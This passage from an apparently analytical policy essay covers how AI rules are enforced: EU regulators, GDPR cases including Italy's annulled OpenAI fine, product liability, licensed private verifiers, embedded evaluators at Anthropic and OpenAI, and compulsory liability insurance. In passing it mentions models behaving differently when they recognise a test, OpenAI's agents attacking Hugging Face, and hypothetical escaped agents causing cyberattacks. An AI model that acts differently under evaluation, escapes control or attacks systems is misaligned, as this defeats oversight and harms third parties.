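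The Commission has gained a second way to act against OpenAI. At the end of August, ChatGPT came under the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The Commission enforces that tier and can fine companies up to 6% of turnover. But the law concerns risks from services offered to the public and would be hard to apply to an internal test.

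### A regulator that also negotiates trade

The AI Office is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency. Its legal authority comes from the 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who make the Commission's main decisions collectively. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. No single national leader can therefore stop a case. But the commissioners also negotiate tariffs with the United States, so they may have to decide whether fining an American developer is worth a trade dispute.

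The US government has made that choice harder. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries that fined or regulated American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. That spring, his administration objected to the Commission's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the EU's platform rules, from entering the United States.

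This pressure may have delayed one case. In September 2025 the Commission put off a fine against Google over its advertising business, and news reports attributed the delay to an objection from Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner. A few days later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. It also published the code of practice despite the American objections. In July 2026 it fined Google another €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

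World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* (2026) argues that foreign governments can use threats to make enforcement worse for Europe than doing nothing. That is plausible, but its own example is the July fine, which the Commission did impose. If the threats have worked, they have more likely led to smaller fines or to cases that nobody opened. Outsiders can't measure either effect without knowing what the Commission would have done otherwise.

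Moving enforcement to an independent EU agency would separate it from trade policy, but this would be legally difficult because the EU's courts limit how much discretion the Commission can give an agency. National governments also have reasons to resist. When the Commission proposed to centralize more AI Act enforcement in the AI Office, several governments, including Italy's and Germany's, objected that this would weaken national regulators, according to MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*.

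### The Digital Omnibus

That proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law that the Commission published in November 2025. Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part in May 2026. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) calls the deal the first real political acknowledgment that some companies found the original act very hard to apply.

The main change is a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for systems such as software that ranks job applicants will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports these dates and a new ban on AI systems that generate child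 sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent.

The deal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place and didn't postpone their enforcement, so frontier developers gained much less than companies that sell hiring software. This is a reason to doubt that American pressure was the main cause of the delay, because Washington had complained mostly about the treatment of large American companies. Another explanation is that Europe wasn't ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be its contact point for supervising AI systems.

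The other part of the package would change the GDPR. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to give developers a clearer legal basis for training on personal data and redefine what counts as personal data. If these changes pass, some practices that privacy authorities now investigate may become lawful. Lawmakers can thus reduce enforcement without interfering with an authority's independence.

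### Ireland and the lead-authority rule

The GDPR requires each national authority to act with complete independence. A government can dismiss the head of an authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, a protection close to the one FTC members lost in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The EU Court of Justice enforces the independence requirement strictly. In 2014 it ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. The authorities can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. That is more than the AI Act's maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, but less than its maximum for prohibited uses of AI.

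A company whose services cross borders normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU office. This spares it separate investigations in 30 countries (the 27 EU members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and now OpenAI have their European headquarters in Ireland, partly because of its corporate taxes. Ireland has about five million people, but its Data Protection Commission (DPC) is therefore the lead authority for services used across the continent.

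Critics have long accused the DPC of being slow. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint about Meta on May 25, 2018, the first day the GDPR applied. In January 2025, an EU court ruled that the DPC had to investigate it further. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) describes that case and noyb's objection to the 2025 appointment of Niamh Sweeney, who had worked for Meta for nearly eight years, as one of Ireland's three commissioners. Industry experience can help a regulator, but such hires are also a common route to regulatory capture, and the GDPR's guarantee of independence doesn't prevent them.

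Other authorities can overrule Ireland. The lead authority has to send them its draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority sits, makes a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority. In the WhatsApp case, the DPC proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Several authorities objected, the board told the DPC to raise the amount, and the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021. Two years later the board made the DPC fine Meta €1.2 billion over data transfers to the United States, although the DPC hadn't proposed a fine.

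This procedure works much better when the lead authority issues a lenient draft than when it issues none. If the lead authority never finishes its investigation, the others have nothing to object to. They can, however, impose emergency measures in their own countries for up to three months and ask the board to extend them, as Norway did against Meta's targeted advertising in 2023. A new EU regulation will also set deadlines for cross-border investigations from April 2027, generally 15 months with a possible extension.

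The DPC has been quicker on AI. In June 2024, it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024, it went to Ireland's High Court to stop X from using such posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says these actions changed how companies operate but set no legal precedent.

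Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry involving Grok in February 2026, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). On December 4, the DPC said it had been talking to several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026).

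### Fines imposed and fines collected

Ireland has imposed €4.04 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had collected about €20 million of that by January 2026, or 0.5%. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) gives the figures by year:

| Year of fine | Imposed | Collected by January 2026 |
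|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |

The companies may still have to pay these fines. Under Irish law a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and most of the large ones are under appeal. The DPC told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that it hadn't written any of them off. But delay weakens deterrence. If a company discounts future costs at 8% a year and owes no interest, a €1 billion fine due in five years is equivalent to paying about €681 million today.

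Courts overturn some fines on appeal. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the national authority hadn't properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or whether the amount was proportionate. The authority can reassess the case and may still impose a new fine. Fines are also rare. Between 2018 and 2023 only 1.3% of GDPR cases led to one, although many of the others were probably minor complaints.

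### Italy's case against OpenAI

OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority and each national authority could act alone. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there.

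The ban worked quickly. In April the Garante suspended it in return for a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and added an age check. Chiara (2025) reports that OpenAI also set up a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

The formal case took much longer. The Garante opened proceedings on January 26, 2024. On November 2 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, told people too little about the use of their data, and failed to check users' ages or report the March 2023 breach to the Garante. OpenAI had also failed to run a campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

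Between those two dates, on February 15, 2024, the DPC had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the Garante's whole decision for that reason, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had never paid the fine, because the court had suspended it in 2025 in exchange for a guarantee of the full amount.

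The Garante had tried to divide the case by sending Ireland the part about continuing violations and keeping the violations it considered complete before February 2024. Judge Damiana Colla rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, if a company acquires a main EU office while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first one has already made a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion concerned continuing violations, but the opinion uses the word "mainly", which Colla took to leave room for completed ones. She also reasoned that a court shouldn't have to decide what kind of violation occurred before it knows which authority may judge the violation.

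Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the ruling may leave some violations that no authority can punish. Ireland's power as lead authority comes from OpenAI's office there, and the completed violations happened before the DPC had recognized that office. A dozen authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU office. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open one, have it recognized a month before a fine, and defeat every pending national case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), instead presumes that Ireland will take over the alleged violations.

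The objection is stronger than the law firm's answer. Colla's rule is clear and easy to apply, but she didn't explain how Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before it became the lead authority. But there is no good evidence that OpenAI planned this outcome, and the court made no finding about the company's motives. OpenAI incorporated the Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach but before Italy's ban, and companies usually prepare such a step well in advance.

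The ruling may not last, because the Garante could challenge it in the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, and the EU Court of Justice could settle the question for every member state. Colla also confirmed that any authority can still take urgent provisional measures, so another emergency ban like the one in 2023 is possible. As of March 2026, however, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

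### When an authority doesn't act

The GDPR gives people more control over an inactive regulator than US federal law does. Someone who thinks a company has misused their data can complain to a national authority. If the authority neither handles the complaint nor reports on its progress within three months, that person can take the authority to court. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. But it held in 2024 that an authority that finds a violation doesn't always have to impose a fine or other measure. A judge can therefore make a regulator investigate and respond to a complaint, but can seldom make it penalize the company.

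People can also sue the company directly if they can show that the violation harmed them, though the harm needn't be serious. Member states can let consumer groups sue without naming a victim, which avoids the standing problem that such groups have in American federal courts. In May 2025, a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. The group didn't need the Irish authority to act before the court heard its case, but it lost because the judges found on a preliminary review that Meta's plan was lawful.

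The AI Act offers much less. The AI Office has opened channels for public complaints, whistleblower reports and objections from companies that build on other developers' models, but none of these obliges the Commission to start a case. The EU treaties allow a lawsuit against an institution that unlawfully fails to act, once the plaintiff has asked it to act and waited two months. But a private plaintiff generally has to show that the missing decision would have concerned them directly and individually. A competitor might be able to show this, but a citizen worried about a skipped safety test almost certainly couldn't. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, can criticize the Commission but can't give it orders.

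### Product liability from December 9, 2026

A new Product Liability Directive will help injured people sue without a regulator's involvement. It covers products that companies put on the EU market after December 9, 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by then. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, while American courts still face the question of whether it is one in the chatbot cases. Older AI products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers will probably argue about whether a major update to a chatbot makes it a new product.

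As in American product liability cases, the injured person has to prove a defect and causation but not carelessness. Proof is easier than before because a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume whatever the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to disprove it. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or EU representative.

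The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In most countries a developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense could matter for AI because even experts can't reliably predict what a new model will do.

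The Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. The directive would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a violation of a legal duty had caused the AI system's harmful output. This would have helped victims of discrimination and other harms that the product rules don't cover. In February 2025, the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states.

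The announcement came the same week US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation in a speech in Paris. Virkkunen denied that American pressure had led the Commission to retreat from some of its rules. The timing is weak evidence against her denial, since European industry had lobbied against the proposal for years and several governments already doubted that they needed it. Without the proposed rules, someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system still has to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law or the fault rules of one of 27 countries.

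## Private auditors and compulsory insurance

Public officials often lack the staff to examine frontier models. Some scholars and legislators would therefore give the work to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess whether developers manage their risks adequately. The main worry is that developers will hire the most lenient IVO they can find. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurer assessing the risk loses money if it misjudges it.

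### How licensed verifiers would work

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system of licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators. Every company in the industry has to hire one. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the company and may collect fines from it. Officials check the results, for example by comparing accident rates among each private regulator's customers, and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator whose customers do badly.

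Companies can switch between private regulators, so the regulators compete on price or efficiency. They aren't supposed to compete on safety, because the government has already set the level they must deliver.

Hadfield and Clark want this licensing system because current AI laws require developers to make systems "fair" or "robust" without setting a test for either. Canada's toy rules, by contrast, specify how fast a flame may spread along a doll's fabric. Industry standards bodies could write equally precise tests for AI, but they would be deciding political questions, such as what counts as discrimination, without answering to voters. Under the licensing system, elected governments would choose the goals and private regulators would look for ways to meet them.

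The design suits harms that happen often enough to count. Officials can compare accident rates, but they can't rank private regulators by how many biological attacks their customers' models enabled, because they hope the number will be zero for every regulator. They would have to judge the quality of the testing instead. Weil points out that a government with the expertise to do that would have much less reason to outsource verification.

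### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme that borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark but is voluntary for developers. A licensed private body would certify developers that met its published standards and audit them once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence and product liability) for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. A reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer would lose this protection. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on it after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

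Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will have so many uses that making developers pay for every misuse would be equally unreasonable. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a phone line carries whatever the caller says. Ball also doubts that judges and juries should write the first safety standards.

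Ball would discourage lenient verifiers by having all of a verifier's customers lose their protection from lawsuits if its license is revoked. Suppose developers A and B both choose a verifier known to be lenient, and B's model then causes a disaster. If officials revoke the verifier's license, A loses its protection along with B, so both have a reason to choose a stricter verifier at the start. But if most of the industry used the same verifier, officials might hesitate to revoke its license, because that would expose every large developer to lawsuits at once.

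California's SB 813 would have put a similar exchange into law, with the state attorney general licensing the private bodies. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored it. A legislative committee held the bill in 2025, and by July 2026 it had failed. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht objects that the liability shield attracts developers only while ordinary liability law is unpredictable, so clarifying that law would weaken the program. He also argues that losing the shield comes too late to stop a reckless release, and that developers who expect their next model to transform the world may not worry much about a lawsuit. His point about timing applies to any system that relies on damages.

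Connecticut went further by enacting a law in spring 2026, summarized in Garfunkel Wild's *Connecticut Enacts the AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*. According to Weil, the law includes a multi-year pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes participation as voluntary. Certification will help a company in court but won't fully shield it. The pilot is more cautious than SB 813 because someone harmed by a wrongly certified company can still sue and win.

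### Political insulation after *Slaughter*

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer create an AI regulator whose leaders the president can't dismiss. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues that private verifiers could restore some independence from the president. Officials would influence verifiers mainly when granting or reviewing a license, not through daily orders. The president couldn't fire a verifier's director, and a statute could require a formal process before an agency ended a verifier's contract.

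He also expects verifiers to make the government's claims easier to check. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, outsiders had to trust either evidence the government hadn't disclosed or the company's self-interested reply. An independent test would have given them better evidence. Such tests could also help people who want stricter regulation, since a future administration might protect a favored developer instead of punishing a disfavored one.

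Wilf-Townsend doesn't claim that verifiers would be fully independent. He would leave national security reviews to the government, and he adds that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public agency.

Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, makes a stronger claim in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. He would have private verifiers only measure a model's dangers and leave every decision to fine or halt a developer to elected officials. But the verifiers would report to the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, which the administration has reportedly already told to stop publishing its reviews of models. If they could report only to that unit, the president could suppress their findings too. A statute could prevent this by letting them publish their findings or having them send the same report to Congress and the state attorneys general.

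A reader commenting on Freedman's article asks what would make an administration honor a measurement it dislikes, and nothing in the design would. Verification mainly raises the chance of detecting a violation. In the earlier hypothetical case with a daily fine and one enforcer, raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected penalty from $14.4 million to $25.9 million, which exceeds the firm's $20 million gain. But if the enforcer never acts, the expected penalty is zero however good the report is.

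Licensing also gives officials a new way to apply pressure. An agency could threaten the license of a verifier that had cleared a company the president disliked. The verifier could contest a revocation in court, but it might instead change its next report to keep its license.

### How much public power a private body may hold

The Constitution limits how far Congress can give government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which large coal producers and miners' representatives could fix wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a system in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission made the final decision. The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), letting the Federal Communications Commission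 rely on a private company's financial projections for a telephone subsidy fund because the commission kept the power to decide.

The law on enforcement by private bodies is less settled. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that Congress had given a private horse racing authority too much power to investigate and punish. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2025 and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*.

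Under these cases, Congress can probably let a verifier test models and report what it finds. To be constitutional, a private regulator that writes binding rules and collects fines, as Hadfield and Clark propose, would need an agency above it with real power to overrule it. The president can dismiss that agency's head, so this oversight would make the system less independent of politics. A voluntary program is easier to defend because the developer has agreed to the private body's rules. States have more freedom because the limits on what Congress may delegate don't directly bind them, although some state constitutions contain similar limits.

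### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors hired by the companies they audit comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet audits often sold for less than it cost to take the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them.

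Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to hire one of these private audit firms. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a package of four changes:

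- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

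The researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without telling those auditors in advance. At these plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, which avoided the regulator's attention and looked less suspicious than perfect compliance.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors.

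About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply in other industries.

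### Auditors that AI developers choose and pay

In most IVO proposals, the developer chooses and pays its verifier, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Supporters rely on the threat of losing a license to keep verifiers honest, but Gujarat's auditors faced that threat too. Weil compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies that gave risky securities good grades before the 2008 financial crisis. The issuers paid for the grades and could switch to another agency.

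The comparison with Gujarat is probably too harsh in one respect. Gujarat's regulator treated most audit reports as a formality, and few outsiders read the report on a small textile plant. Journalists and rival researchers would examine a report on OpenAI closely, so an obviously false one could ruin the verifier's reputation. But these outsiders couldn't check claims based on confidential evidence.

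A government could copy much of the Gujarat package by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a fee on developers, like the one New York will charge to fund its oversight office. This would remove most of the verifiers' incentive to please developers. But developers could no longer choose their verifier, and that choice is supposed to make Hadfield and Clark's private regulators improve. The government could keep some competition by giving more assignments to verifiers whose work proved most accurate.

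Checking auditors' work is harder for AI than for pollution. A second inspector can repeat a sulfur dioxide reading with the same equipment, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. A bonus for matching the second evaluator might therefore reward conformity more than accuracy. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and evaluators' independence. Repeat checks could start with simpler questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework and reported the actual scores. Illinois could try this when its yearly audit requirement begins in 2028.

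Plant owners in Gujarat had reason to fear an accurate audit because the regulator could order a plant to close or cut off its electricity. Without that threat, better auditing wouldn't have cleaned up the plants. AI developers would have much less reason to change if honest reports about them went to an agency that never penalizes developers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On October 15, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun this work. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent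 chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), describes narrower terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
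| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Company's control | Can require redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. It also shows how much a company can withhold from publication even without a veto. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

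The access still produced useful information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number.

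Deeper access may lead to more redaction, because evaluators see more commercial secrets. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, a consulting firm and one of Anthropic's own evaluators, fits that standard poorly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that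 Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic's announcement said that pooled or government funding would be better, though neither source exists yet.

METR also has ties to AI developers. They give it free access to their models, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because of those ties and partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The paper is right about revocation, but its conclusion is too sweeping, since METR did correct the impression left by Anthropic's August report. Amodei compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no legal right to remove its supervisors. A law could give evaluators a similar right of access and require them to send an unredacted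 report to a state attorney general, whose office could keep the trade secrets confidential.

### Replacing the auditor with an insurer

An insurer that misses a danger has to pay for the damage, while an auditor that misses it may lose customers. Weil would therefore require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, with the government setting the minimum coverage. An insurer could hire the same experts an IVO would, or even hire an IVO, but the experts would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong.

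His main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical and other products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of a dangerous new technology because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the testing. This still works because unsafe products usually hurt the people who buy them, so customers demand safety. That demand is a weaker check on AI developers, because a cyberattack by an escaped model may hurt people who aren't the developer's customers.

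Insurance also addresses the problem of judgment-proof companies. Suppose a hypothetical developer's activities have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If the developer has $10 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A law then requires it to insure the first $30 billion:

| Invented example, per year | No insurance | First $30 billion insured |
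|---|---|---|
| Premium before the insurer's costs and profit | $0 | $30 million |
| Expected loss from the developer's own assets | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total expected cost to the developer | $10 million | $40 million |
| Expected harm that nobody pays for | $40 million | $10 million |

Now suppose a $25 million security program would eliminate the danger. An uninsured developer that cared only about money would skip it, because it would save the developer just $10 million. An insured developer would buy it, because it would save $40 million.

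The insured developer reaches that decision only if the insurer notices the security program and lowers the premium. If the premium stays at $30 million whatever the developer does, the program still saves it only $10 million. For smaller harms, a fixed premium could even make things worse than having no insurance, because a developer that would otherwise have to pay all of a possible $5 billion judgment would pay nothing extra if fully insured. Weil therefore wants developers to keep paying part of each loss, as drivers do through a deductible, and insurers to inspect them throughout the year.

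### Pricing a danger with no history

Insurers have little experience of losses from frontier AI and none of an AI catastrophe. Weil replies that they have priced new risks before. They covered satellite launches before there was a record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers could base a premium on a model's computing power, test results and planned uses, and charge more when a developer was hard to assess, which would give secretive companies a financial reason to become more transparent.

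This works best for losses that occur fairly often. Suppose three insurers put the yearly chance of the $50 billion disaster at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 percent. Before costs and profit, they would charge $15 million, $30 million and $90 million a year to cover the first $30 billion, and the developer would take the cheapest offer. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, the cheapest insurer is charging half of what it should, but it has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. By the time anyone found the mistake, the managers who set the price could have collected their bonuses and retired.

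The insurer can be judgment-proof too. One with $5 billion in capital could sell $30 billion of coverage, collect premiums for years and go bankrupt after a disaster. Regulators would have to make it hold more capital or share the risk with other insurers. They could do this without evaluating any AI model, since the policy states the most the insurer might owe. They would find it harder to estimate the chance that one flaw, copied across the industry, would lead to claims against several developers at once.

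Weil concedes that premiums will barely reflect extremely unlikely catastrophes. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. So insurance would reduce the need for government expertise but not eliminate it.

A policy would normally last a year and cover all of a developer's operations. The insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and they could cause harm long after the developer had stopped paying premiums, so the law would have to require coverage for later claims as well.

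### Losses too large for any policy

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. No private insurer could pay for a disaster of that size, so he suggests several additions to compulsory insurance.

One option is to make developers share the cost of a catastrophe, as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each US reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion.

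Suppose five AI developers each owed up to $4 billion after a catastrophe at any of them. Their combined $20 billion, plus $30 billion of insurance, would cover the whole $50 billion loss in the earlier example. If each developer had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing such a loss, each would owe an average of $20 million a year. Of that, $16 million would come from its rivals' mistakes, so the developers would have a strong reason to watch one another. Nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

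AI developers would find this harder, because they compete with one another and keep their methods secret. There are also far fewer AI developers than reactors, and a catastrophe that made investors abandon AI could leave all the developers short of money when their contributions were due. Congress also made a concession to the nuclear industry by capping operators' total liability at roughly the amount the system could raise, whereas Weil would give AI developers no immunity.

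The government could pay for part of the largest losses, as it promises to under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. That law caps total payments at $100 billion a year, less than a hundredth of the COVID-19 estimate, though Congress could set a higher limit for AI. A free public guarantee would subsidize risky development, but officials would have to estimate the risk themselves to charge a fair price. The terrorism program also depends on political judgment, because it pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an event as terrorism. No secretary certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. An AI program should specify what triggers payment, or an administration could decide whether to pay insurers based on whether it favors the company they cover.

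Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. If an escaped agent does $2 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion, the expected loss from a catastrophe was $50 million. A punitive award of that size would make the developer pay for the risk while it still had the money. Such awards would be useful in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where the actual harm was small compared with what similar failures might cause.

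Courts would find the award hard to justify. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and this award would be 25 times the compensation. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), however, the Court upheld a much higher ratio, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. The plaintiff would also have to prove the 1 in 1,000 figure. If the defendant's expert said 1 in 100,000, the same calculation would give $500,000.

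### Why insurance needs liability law

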